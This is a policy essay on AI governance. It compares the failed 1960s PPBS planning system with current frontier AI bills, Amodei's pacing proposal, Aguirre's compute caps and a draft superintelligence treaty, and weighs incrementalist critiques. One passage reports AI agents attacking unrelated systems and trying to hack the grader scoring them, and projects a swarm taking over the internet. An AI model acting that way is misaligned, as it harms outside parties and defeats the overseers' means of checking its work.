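# What the collapse of comprehensive government planning suggests for ambitious AI governance blueprints

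## What comprehensive planning was, and what an AI governance blueprint is

The US government used the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) from 1965 to 1971 to try to plan the spending of its civilian agencies as one system, then gave up the attempt. Agencies had to group their spending by objective, compare different ways of reaching each objective, and show costs several years ahead. An AI governance blueprint is a proposal that designs the rules, institutions and enforcement for artificial intelligence together and in advance. Like the budget reformers of the 1960s, its drafters want to settle the goals first and then design the parts centrally to meet them.

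An obvious weak point in the comparison is that PPBS governed how officials prepared a budget, while an AI regime governs what companies may build and sell. A department that disliked PPBS could fill in the papers badly, but a company that dislikes an AI rule can also sue, lobby or move. PPBS was also a procedure, and the government never carried out a grand plan that turned out to be wrong. Any lesson for AI therefore has to come from features the two efforts share, such as goals that officials fix in advance, a single design for very different organizations, and a need for many forecasts and measurements.

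### From the Pentagon to the whole government

PPBS began in the Department of Defense. Smith (1965), in *Planning, Programming and Budgeting*, a report from George Washington University, described the disjointed process it replaced. Before 1961 the Army, Navy and Air Force each planned separately, while the department budgeted under headings such as "Personnel" and "Maintenance" that had little to do with the plans. The budget covered only one year, though many of the weapons in it would not be ready for three, five or even ten years.

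Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, proposed a remedy in a 1960 book with Roland McKean. When President Kennedy took office in 1961, he made Hitch the department's comptroller, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, asked Hitch to put the remedy into practice. Hitch's system sorted forces by military mission instead of by service, required close analysis of the alternatives for each mission, and added a five-year program of forces and costs. As Smith noted, it also shifted control over management from the services to the Secretary's office.

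At a Cabinet meeting on 25 August 1965, President Lyndon Johnson extended the idea to the rest of the government. In *Statement by the President to Cabinet Members and Agency Heads*, Johnson (1965) said the new system would let the government identify its national goals "with precision and on a continuing basis", choose the most urgent, search for the cheapest effective means to them, show costs beyond the next year, and measure performance. In a memorandum the same day, the White House (1965) told agency heads to start developing their plans at once.

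Agencies had little time to adopt PPBS. According to GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, the Bureau of the Budget (the President's budget office) issued Bulletin 66-3 on 12 October 1965, requiring 22 departments and agencies to adopt the system and encouraging 17 smaller ones to do so. Each had ten days to name a responsible official, another twenty to make a tentative choice of program categories, and until 1 February 1966 to finish its program structure. Agencies first used the system in May 1966, in their rough spending plans for a fiscal year starting fourteen months later. Held (1966), in *PPBS comes to Washington*, noted that Johnson had called it "revolutionary", and remarked that it sounded "merely sensible".

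In April 1968, 22 departments and agencies were still required to use the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS). According to GAO, the government-wide effort ran well behind schedule and formally ended in 1971 "with remarkably little comment". The Defense Department kept its own version and was still using it when GAO reported in 1997.

### One program through a budget year

The planning system used five documents. The Bureau defined them most fully in Bulletin 68-9 of 12 April 1968, which is in the CIA's *OMB Bulletins 1968* (1968), a file of budget instructions that the agency declassified in 2013. As an example, suppose that in 1968 a department pays for city bus services, commuter rail and urban roads, and is preparing its budget for fiscal year 1970, which will begin in July 1969.

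The **program structure** comes first, because the other papers use its headings. It sorts everything the department does by purpose, at three levels. An agency would generally have five to ten broad program categories, such as "urban transportation." Subcategories divide each category into groups of similar outputs, which for urban transportation might be peak-hour commuting and travel for people without cars. Program elements are the lowest level, and each has a definable and preferably countable output, such as bus trips provided. An element may include work from several offices and several appropriations (the separate sums that Congress votes).

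This regrouping was the radical part of the scheme. In 1965, as Smith pointed out, federal transport work was spread across the Federal Aviation Agency, the Coast Guard, the Department of Commerce and other agencies, and nobody could find a national transport objective in the budget. Smith expected a budget arranged by national objectives to change who held power and who got the money.

In the first quarter of 1968 the Bureau sends the department an **issue letter** listing the "Major Program Issues", which are questions that need a decision in this budget cycle and have large consequences for cost or policy. For urban transportation, the issue might be whether new federal money should go to rail lines or express buses. The Bureau also requests studies in the letter, and the department replies with a list of those it has under way or plans to start.

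A **special study** (in full, a Special Analytic Study) supplies the evidence. Analysts estimate what each option would cost, how many passengers it would carry and who would benefit. The Bureau set no format or length. Some studies had to be finished within the year, while others ran longer to improve the data and concepts behind later decisions. The Bureau conceded that departments would sometimes lack the staff or data to do a study. The department then had to state what basis it had for its choice.

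The **program memorandum** is at most 20 pages long. It sets out the issue, compares rail with buses on cost and effectiveness, gives the department head's recommendation and reasons, and notes any change in the law that the choice would need. Drafts go to the Bureau on a staggered schedule and do not commit the department to anything. The department head makes the final decisions between July and September.

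The **program and financial plan** covers all of a department's programs, including those not in dispute. For each program element, it shows outputs and costs over seven years, in this example 1968 (the past year), 1969 (the current year), 1970 (the budget year) and the four years to 1974. One table translates the program headings back into appropriations, because Congress still voted money in that form. The Bureau wanted the later years to show only what existing decisions, and those the department was now recommending, would commit the government to. The paper is therefore not a five-year plan, though it is easily mistaken for one. If the department recommends one rail line and hopes to build a second one day, the plan includes the first line's construction costs for 1971 to 1974 but nothing for the second.

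On 30 September the department submits the final memoranda, the studies and the plan, along with its budget and legislative proposals. The Bureau reviews them from October to December and makes recommendations to the President, who decides. The budget goes to Congress in January. The department revises the plan to match the President's decisions by 15 February, and by then a new issue letter may already have arrived.

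The 1968 version was less ambitious than the original. According to GAO, the first instructions let an agency put unlimited proposals into its financial plan without regard to its budget. The Bureau later confined the plan to budgeted activities. After finding that many memoranda contained no analysis of major alternatives, it also sharply cut the number of issues agencies had to cover. By April 1968, a category with no major issue needed no program memorandum. PPBS is therefore an imperfect test of comprehensive planning, since its own managers had begun to narrow it within three years.

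### Synoptic planning, incrementalism and deep uncertainty

Planning theorists call the ideal behind Johnson's list *synoptic planning*. It means fixing all the goals first, examining all the options and their consequences, and choosing the best overall plan. A synoptic planner of city transport would first settle what urban travel is for and how much speed, cost, clean air and access for the poor each matter. The planner would then compare every mix of roads, buses and rail against that standard.

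*Incrementalism* means comparing a few options close to present policy, trying one, and adjusting based on the results. For example, an official might start from last year's bus grant, consider raising it by five or ten per cent, try one of these increases and check ridership. Much ordinary budgeting works this way. GAO described federal budgeting in the years before 1977 as incremental changes to an accepted base of past spending.

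PPBS leaned heavily towards the synoptic ideal but did not reach it. Johnson told the Cabinet that "no system, no matter how refined, can make decisions for you". In Bulletin 68-9 the Bureau said it did not expect "once-and-for-all answers" and warned that absolute uniformity could do harm. Agencies also repeated the exercise every year, which would be unnecessary if a plan were complete and correct.

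Both methods get harder under *deep uncertainty*, when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how likely each future is, or how to value the outcomes. Ordinary risk is milder. An insurer does not know which houses will burn but has a good idea how many. The PPBS analysts knew that their estimates were shaky, and Smith recommended testing any model of a decision against a range of possible real-world situations. That advice helps a transport analyst who can list the plausible ridership figures, but it helps much less when the analyst does not know which possibilities to test.

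*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) argues that AI policy is often in that harder position. According to the paper, a model's average error during training falls fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, but the particular abilities that come with the improvement can appear suddenly. One of its examples is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to resist AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2% of the problems, and then OpenAI's o3 model solved over 25%. The paper concludes that regulators may not understand a capability until it is too late to intervene effectively.

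One such case shows that a good judge can be wrong about timing, but not that nobody can forecast AI. Disagreement about what AI is makes a better illustration. Kolt and colleagues describe a debate in which some people treat AI as a highly consequential software product or service, while others see it as a transformation of the whole of society that brings unprecedented risks. Scholars and practitioners disagree about the goals, scope and timing of regulation, often along the lines of discipline or research community.

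More data may not end this dispute, because part of it concerns what regulation is for. Waiting also carries risks for lawmakers. Kolt and colleagues compare the situation to a pandemic, in which lockdowns and border closures work far better early, while information is still poor, than after the disease has spread beyond containment. Governments that wait until the experts agree may miss the best time to act, though acting at once risks basing the rules on a wrong picture of the technology.

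### Placing an AI regime on four scales

"Comprehensive" can mean several things, and an argument against one of them may not apply to the others. It helps to rate any AI regime separately on breadth, detail, centralisation and ease of revision.

Breadth is the range of systems, uses and companies that a regime covers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies across economic sectors, while China's interim measures of 2023 bind only providers of generative AI services, which produce text or images. An even narrower law could cover only frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

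Detail is how much rule-makers settle in the text rather than leave to later judgement. A compute threshold, which sets a legal line at a specific amount of computation used to train a model, is more detailed than a duty to take reasonable care.

A blueprint is more centralised when fewer bodies make the decisions. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave tasks to many agencies, which had wide discretion in carrying them out. A system in which a single regulator must approve each model before its release is highly centralised.

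Ease of revision is the hardest of the four to judge, because a rule that is easy to improve is often easy to abolish. Kolt and colleagues compared how governments can change several AI frameworks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls its voluntary risk framework a "living document" and promises regular reviews. An American president can rewrite an executive order alone, and in January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI. Kolt and colleagues think the AI Act itself would be difficult to amend, but the EU can adjust some key provisions through secondary legislation, technical standards and a code of practice.

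PPBS scores high on all four. It was broad, it was detailed down to the page limit, and the Bureau ran it from the centre, although each agency wrote its own program structure. It was also easy to revise. The Bureau issued new instructions in July 1967 and replaced them in April 1968, without needing a vote in Congress. PPBS therefore did not fail because its text was rigid, which suggests that an amendment clause may not be enough to keep an AI law from failing.

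Different views of planning lead to three positions on AI governance. Some people argue that a government must plan the whole regime together, before the danger arrives, because its parts depend on one another. Others reply that nobody knows enough to do this well, and that governments should change a few things at a time and learn from the results. A third group would write binding rules now, with a procedure for changing thresholds and duties as the evidence comes in.

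## The case for designing AI governance as a whole

The officials who brought PPBS to Washington wanted to plan the government's spending as a whole, mainly because programs affect one another and because whatever an agency starts this year uses up money for years afterwards. Charles Schultze ran the Bureau of the Budget from 1965 to early 1968, and Henry Rowen, an economist from RAND, was his assistant director when the system began. Both later defended this kind of analysis in print, but claimed less for it than President Johnson had.

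### The planners' argument

In *Policy Analysis as Heuristic Aid*, written about a decade later, Rowen gave the example of farm policy. The government had some programs to irrigate more farmland and others to take farmland out of cultivation. Each could meet its own target while working against the other, and an official who looked at only one would not notice the conflict.

Schultze's Bureau asked agencies to estimate costs several years ahead because of the worry about past decisions. The first year of a large project is often the cheapest. Once a department begins a rail line, it has in practice settled most of the line's construction spending for the following years, although Congress votes one year at a time and may never have debated the total.

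Schultze published his defence in 1968 as *The Politics and Economics of Public Spending*. He accepted that politicians often strike bargains without agreeing on goals, and he did not expect analysis to replace the bargaining. He wanted analysts to join in as "partisan efficiency advocates", pressing for whatever achieved most for the money. Rowen went further. He thought that an analyst's task was usually to find a better option rather than the best one, that partial analysis was useful, and that a government needs agreement only "on the next step". An incrementalist could agree with most of that. The planners' remaining claim is that somebody should look at connected decisions side by side before anyone makes them, which is much less ambitious than setting every national goal.

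Paul Schulman, a political scientist, made a bolder argument in "Nonincremental Policy Making" (*American Political Science Review*, 1975). He argued that some undertakings cannot be built up in the small steps that incrementalism relies on, and his main example was the American crewed space program. A rocket that can carry astronauts only halfway to the Moon does not provide half the value of Apollo. Below a certain level of money, staff and political commitment, such a program achieves nothing, so the government has to commit to nearly the full scale at the start.

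Schulman also saw a weakness in these programs. They need so much public support to get started that they tend to either grow or decay rather than hold steady. For example, Rowen described how NASA, as Apollo neared its end, searched widely for jobs its astronauts could do within its likely budgets.

The argument covers only policies that have a threshold. Feeding some schoolchildren does some good even if the government doesn't feed all of them. Applying Schulman's argument to AI therefore requires showing that at least some AI rules have a threshold, as Apollo did.

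### Why a partial AI regime might fail

Rules for governing AI can depend on one another. Suppose a law requires a company to test each new model before releasing it. The company could still use an untested model internally to write code, operate its systems and help build the next model, so the law has to cover internal use too. Because outsiders cannot see this use, someone has to check from inside the company. If that inspector finds a problem, an authority has to be able to order a halt, and there has to be a penalty for ignoring the order.

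Several groups have made this point about particular plans. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its comments on one frontier AI blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology noted that a requirement to test before release would bind companies only as far as the government agency had the staff and tools to keep up. It also found that the blueprint's other duties would have consequences only if companies were liable for severe harms, yet the drafters had stated liability as a single principle and left the working standard for later. In September 2026, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that voluntary openness by AI companies would keep falling short without binding federal standards.

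This dependence also makes the designer's job harder. If the rest of the regime depends on liability, a badly written liability clause weakens all of it, and the designer has to get more things right at once.

Competition is also part of the case, because companies cannot take some safety steps alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that companies slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He sorted the steps by who could take them. A company can let in outside evaluators on its own, and Anthropic promised to do so. Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress need the whole industry, and some of that coordination is legally difficult without government support because competition law restricts agreements among rivals to slow down. Any arrangement with China needs governments.

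According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei put the usual gap between the American labs at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at six to twelve months at most. If only the leading lab waited two or three months before using each new model in its research, it could lose most of its advantage during the first wait.

However, some evidence suggests that some safeguards can spread without a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described a "Race to the Top" in which good practice spreads by itself. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei reported that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The safeguards that spread this way are probably the cheaper ones. A rival can copy a team of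 evaluators at little cost, but when Anthropic holds back a model, the rival's easiest response is to take its customers.

The last part of the argument is that the first failure may do too much damage for governments to wait for it. Amodei's example is a summer 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Amodei told it, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, lawmakers cannot rely on the first disaster to learn which rules they need. The incident also supports a more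 hopeful reading, since it was a small failure that people survived and learned from.

These steps justify a joint design for some AI rules and not for others. A limit on the pace of development has a threshold like Apollo's. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier labs, and if one of them ignored the limit, the others would lose ground and a dangerous model might arrive almost as soon as it would have without the limit. Tracking the specialised chips that train AI models is similar, because developers could move their work to untracked chips. But incident reports from two companies are useful even if three others send none, and the same is true of audits. A government could start on reports and audits without settling the other rules.

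### The bills in Congress

On 4 December 2026 the US Congress had three main proposals for frontier AI before it, none of them law. Rep. Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act the day before, and three House members had published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

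The differences are easiest to see by following one new model from a large company.

Under the revised FRONTIER Act, an independent verification organization would evaluate the model. The company would not have to meet a binding federal safety standard, but the government could still block the model. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July 2026 version set duties that grew with the size of the developer, including published model descriptions, risk management plans, outside audits and reports of serious incidents.

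Under the MONITOR Act, independent organizations would again check the model, but the company would need the regulator's approval before releasing it. Schiff (2026) had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves, and that only a law could place independent monitors inside every AI company.

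The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models both before the companies' own staff used them and before the public did. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block their release. Developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed outsiders. The draft would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, new powers to limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities or what goes into developing them, and to require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

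The Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would wait 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, most duties would start in September 2028. Hashim and colleagues called this delay the draft's biggest problem. A delay is hard to avoid when the parts of a regime depend on one another, because the government has to hire evaluators and write standards before it can hold anyone to them.

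### Amodei's plan and the employees' letter

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November 2026, proposed five elements for a federal law. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Parekh summarised its terms:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever a frontier model started training or internal use, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed third parties would test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
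- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same kind of access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models that passed set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security could not go into training or use.

The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) took the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of commercial pressure on the company, as one would expect from the argument about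 competition. Amodei opposed a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wanted a complete stop and found the 14 days absurdly short. He assumed that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off. On that assumption, waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. The time gained would be smaller in either case, because the company's older models would keep working on the next one during each wait. The length of the wait therefore matters a great deal, and nobody has shown that 60 days is enough.

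Amodei had taken the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter of 28 July 2026, in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, which a government would need before it could enforce any limit on the pace of development. The letter is part of the case for joint design because the employees accepted that no single company, and perhaps no single country, could pace development alone.

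### Closing the gates, and a treaty

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the essay *Keep the Future Human* in 2025. He wants governments to keep the "Gates" closed to AI systems that fully combine high autonomy, generality and capability, while letting companies continue to build "Tool AI", which people can control. His proposals include caps on computation of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running one, along with legal liability and safety rules that tighten as risk rises.

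The plan reaches well beyond AI companies. In its ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, Aguirre called for an "Apollo project" for controllable AI, with public money for security features built into chips and for mathematical proofs that a system has properties such as a working off-switch. He also discussed payments to people whose data train AI, public ownership of shares in AI companies, and some form of basic income for displaced workers. He defended keeping the gates closed by arguing that if humanity waits, almost everyone can still enjoy the benefits later, but a rushed mistake could be final. He conceded that waiting would delay cures for diseases.

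The most detailed blueprint is a draft treaty. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The coalition would also prohibit research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. The researchers believed the agreement would work if governments adopted it at the time, but admitted the political will did not exist.

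Schulman's argument fits best here. A treaty that covered only half the world's large computing centres might change where somebody builds a dangerous system without preventing it. A wrong forecast would also damage the treaty more than any other proposal. If developers learn to build very capable models with much less computation, the treaty's central limit will not cover those models, and the drafters warned that new methods could weaken it.

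### How comprehensive the proposals are

The table gives a rough rating of each proposal on the four scales.

| Proposal | Breadth | Detail | Centralisation | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Narrow: advanced models | Low: no binding safety standards | Medium: one regulator, several verifiers | Fairly easy: verifiers can change their methods |
| MONITOR Act | Narrow: advanced models | Medium: approval before every release | High: the regulator decides on each model | Mixed: only Congress can drop the approval step |
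| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Narrow in companies, wide in stages covered | Medium: officials set standards later | High: government staff test models | Fairly easy for standards and growth limits |
| Amodei's plan | Narrow: companies at or near the frontier | Medium: five principles and a suggested wait | High, though states may add rules | Depends on the eventual law |
| Employees' letter | Very narrow: automated AI development | Low | High: an international effort | Easy: a request binds nobody |
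| *Keep the Future Human* | Very wide | High for computation, low elsewhere | High | Hard: the limits need to hold for years |
| Draft treaty | Wide: large-scale training, chips and research | Very high | Very high | Hard: many governments must agree |

The bills that politicians and journalists call "sweeping" or "comprehensive" do cover a wide range of stages, which in the SAFE AI Act run from internal testing to harm after release. But they apply to only a handful of companies and leave out most of what people ordinarily mean by AI policy, such as rules for software that screens job applicants. The EU's AI Act is far broader. Only Aguirre's essay and the treaty come close to redesigning the whole field, and neither is before a legislature.

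The FRONTIER Act became narrower over time. It started as the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the draft drew heavy criticism for letting federal law displace state rules. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the sponsors took out the part on frontier oversight and introduced it as a bill seven weeks later. The July bill would still have displaced new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. By December, the bill would have let stronger state laws stand.

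Some supporters of these bills also reject the idea of a finished design. The announcement of the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes a bill that can adapt as the technology changes and that states may add to, although Rep. Don Beyer called the outline a "blueprint". In a statement that Capitol Releases published, Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, endorsed the July FRONTIER Act and warned against writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place".

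The objection that nobody can plan the whole future of AI is therefore a good one against Aguirre and the treaty, but weaker against the bills. A regulator watching five companies has a much smaller problem than the Bureau of the Budget had with 22 departments and agencies. The harder question for the bills is whether the regulator can measure what it needs to.

### Whether the companies are writing their own rules

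Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this idea in 1971, arguing that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said that the state laws it had encouraged were damaging start-ups.

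The suspicion is reasonable, because the head of a leading AI company is proposing the law that would govern his competitors, and large companies can spread the cost of audits and paperwork over far more revenue than small ones.

Several features of the plan count against the charge. It exempts companies that are not near the frontier, which include most start-ups. The waiting period would mainly constrain whichever company has the strongest model, which at times has been Anthropic. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and said that obeying the new law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company seeking a shield from regulation would ask for the opposite on both points. The demand also comes from outside industry. The coalition that wrote to the Senate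 included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, and wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set the standards.

The reply is weakest for a company that is catching up. It would face the full cost of testing, inspectors and security as it neared the frontier and began to threaten the leaders. Capability thresholds could have the same effect if today's leaders had passed them before the law took effect. And the people who write the standards will need technical advice, much of which only the big companies can give.

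Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, independent organizations would evaluate the models. If AI companies choose and pay the evaluators, the evaluators will have a reason to please them. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The SAFE AI Act would use government staff instead. The Institute for Security and Technology thought this could be faster and more independent while there are only about five companies to test. But Congress would have to fund enough good evaluators every year.

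## The case against designing it all in advance

Even a regulator with plenty of money and independent evaluators would have to decide what to measure and how much each result should count. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), which became the founding text of incrementalism, Lindblom argued that no official can settle such questions for the whole of a complex problem. Other writers attacked central planning on different grounds. Each argument needs to be tested separately, because a faster computer or a narrower law might answer one but not the others.

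### Lindblom's two methods

Lindblom's "root" method is synoptic planning, in which an official goes back to fundamentals each time and predicts consequences from theory. In his "branch" method, incrementalism, the official starts from existing policy, ignores many possible consequences, and expects to return to the problem soon. Lindblom thought people could manage the root method only on fairly simple problems. On hard ones, he thought, they leave things out whatever method they claim to use, and he preferred to do so deliberately.

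The branch method also makes values easier to handle. Suppose an official must choose between two draft laws on software that screens job applicants. One requires an outside audit every year, and the other requires one every three years and costs employers less. The official may have no idea how to rank fairness against cost in general, but she only has to judge whether the extra audits are worth the extra money.

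People who disagree about goals can still agree on a policy. Lindblom's example was old-age insurance. Liberals in Congress wanted to extend it to strengthen federal welfare programs, while conservatives hoped that extending it would reduce union demands for private pensions. He concluded that agreement on a policy is the only practicable test of whether it is correct. Similarly, someone who fears that a model could escape human control and someone who worries about chatbots giving teenagers bad advice can both support a duty to report serious incidents. But agreement is a weak test when the people who will bear the burden of a policy have no part in it. For example, five AI companies could easily agree on a rule that suits them but harms the public.

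In Lindblom's account, each important interest has a "watchdog", such as a union, a farm lobby or a government agency, that objects to prevent damage or gets it repaired afterwards. He pointed out that no part of the US government planned the distribution of income, yet a policy emerged as farm groups, school boards, tax authorities and many others adjusted to one another. He called this process mutual adjustment and thought it often covered more of society's values than one central office could.

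Lindblom did not claim that every watchdog was strong enough, and he admitted that one agency might destroy something valuable before another could protect it. He replied that central planners lose valuable things too. That is a fair reply about farm prices, which a later Congress can correct, but a weak one if Amodei is right that a swarm of AI agents could soon take over much of the internet, because no watchdog would have time to act.

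Small changes also have the advantage that officials have already seen a similar policy at work and can guess what a slightly different one will do. Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, objected in 1964 that this holds only where present policy is broadly satisfactory and neither the problem nor the available means change much. AI fits these conditions badly. The systems a law covers can change completely while the law stays the same, so last year's results may be of little help in predicting next year's.

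### Hayek and scattered knowledge

Lindblom's official has too little time and brainpower to consider everything. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, had raised a different objection to economists who wanted a planning board to set prices and production targets, which was that no one mind has all the information. If one did, he wrote, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic". Much useful knowledge concerns a particular place and moment, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and the people who have it often cannot write it down or pass it on in time.

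Hayek's alternative was the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

Knowledge about AI can be just as scattered. A nurse knows that staff ignore the hospital's warning software because it goes off forty times a night. An engineer knows which of the company's safety tests an unsafe model can pass. A regulator usually learns both things late, if at all. Proposals to place evaluators inside AI companies are partly an attempt to learn what the engineers know.

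But Hayek made an exception for scientific knowledge, and accepted that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to hold it. Much of what a government needs to know about a frontier model is scientific. Experts can write a test for whether a model helps people build a biological weapon, and repeat it on the next model. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger against a single law for hospitals, employers and schools than against one covering about five companies.

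Hayek's remedy, market prices, does not carry over to AI. The price of tin reflects what people know about it because those who waste tin pay for it. A company that releases a dangerous model may pay for little of the harm it does to strangers, in which case prices don't reflect the danger. Strict liability would make developers pay for that harm, but someone has to write that rule first.

### Problems without a fixed statement

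In 1973 the journal *Policy Sciences* printed two attacks on planning back to back, both by professors at Berkeley. One of them, *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, by the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber, separated "tame" problems, such as a chess puzzle, from "wicked" ones, such as poverty or crime. A chess player knows what the puzzle is and when she has solved it, but nobody can state the problem of poverty without already favouring a solution. Someone who blames poor schooling will favour better schools, and someone who blames a weak regional economy will favour creating jobs.

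AI risk fits this description. If the danger is that terrorists will misuse models, a government should limit who has them. If the danger is that a few companies will grow too powerful, it should do nearly the opposite and spread the models widely. Analysis cannot show which policy is best until people agree on which danger they mean.

Rittel and Webber also held that solutions to wicked problems cannot be tried out without lasting consequences. A city cannot build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it, because by then people have lost their homes and others have arranged their lives around the road. This is a problem for a planner who hopes to get things right at the first attempt, but also for Lindblom, whose official learns from mistakes. Rittel and Webber made the second criticism themselves, arguing that small improvements can make a bad arrangement harder to replace,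 as when an office computerises its paperwork and then finds that reorganising costs more than before.

Rittel and Webber claimed too much when they called every wicked problem essentially unique. Taken strictly, that would rule out learning anything about AI laws from a 1960s budget system, or about one city's freeways from another's. Their claim that planners cannot learn by trial and error is also too general. A government can easily shorten a reporting deadline after a year, but it cannot recall an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) once thousands of people have copies.

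### The causes a planner would have to know

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist who had already criticised PPBS as unworkable, wrote the other essay, *If Planning is Everything, Maybe it's Nothing* (1973). He defined planning as controlling the future by present acts, and asked what a planner would need to know to do it. For farm policy, she would have to understand crops, distribution and markets, and know what would persuade farmers to plant the right things and whether money for seed and fertiliser would arrive on time. She would need the same knowledge about energy, transport and industry, and about how each of these affects the others, which Wildavsky thought people understood least.

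A rule on testing AI models makes similar demands. The tests have to detect the danger, the companies need a reason to run them honestly, and the agency needs enough staff when the model arrives. Errors also build on one another, because each step in a plan relies on the one before. Suppose a regime depends on five forecasts in a row, and each has an 80% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

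Wildavsky added that planning requires lasting power as well as knowledge. If new rulers change the objectives, the plan ends, as happened when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI.

The essay's most famous claim is that planning "fails everywhere it has been tried." This is partly because Wildavsky defines planning as control of the future, which hardly anyone achieves. He saw part of this problem himself. He imagined one plan that aimed for 4% growth and got 3%, and another that aimed for 10% and got 6%. The second missed its target by more but left the country richer. He thought it was better to ask what had happened that would not have happened without the plan. A safety law that stops some dangerous releases and misses others might pass that test, even though it would not control the future.

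Wildavsky's evidence came from national economic plans, mainly in poor countries but also in France and Japan. A law for frontier AI companies is far narrower than those plans were, but his point about causes still applies to its individual parts. Nobody has tried a 60-day waiting period across the industry, so nobody knows what companies would do during it.

### The versions of one AI regime

A worked example helps show which of these arguments depend on computing power. Suppose an AI regime involves 12 design choices, such as which models it covers, who tests them, how soon companies must report incidents, and how large the fines are. Each choice has three options. A root analyst has to consider every combination, which means 3¹², or 531,441, versions. A branch analyst starts from the present regime and changes one choice at a time. Each choice has two other options, so she has only 24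 versions to consider.

If an analyst needs one working day for each version and works 250 days a year, the gap looks like this:

| Choices changed from the present regime | Number of versions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 24 | About a month |
| Two | 264 | About one year |
| Three | 1,760 | About seven years |
| Any number, including none | 531,441 | About 2,100 years |

The numbers support Lindblom's view that nobody can do the root analysis by hand. On their own, though, they are now a weak argument against planning, because a computer that scored a million versions a second would finish in about half a second, provided it had a way to score them.

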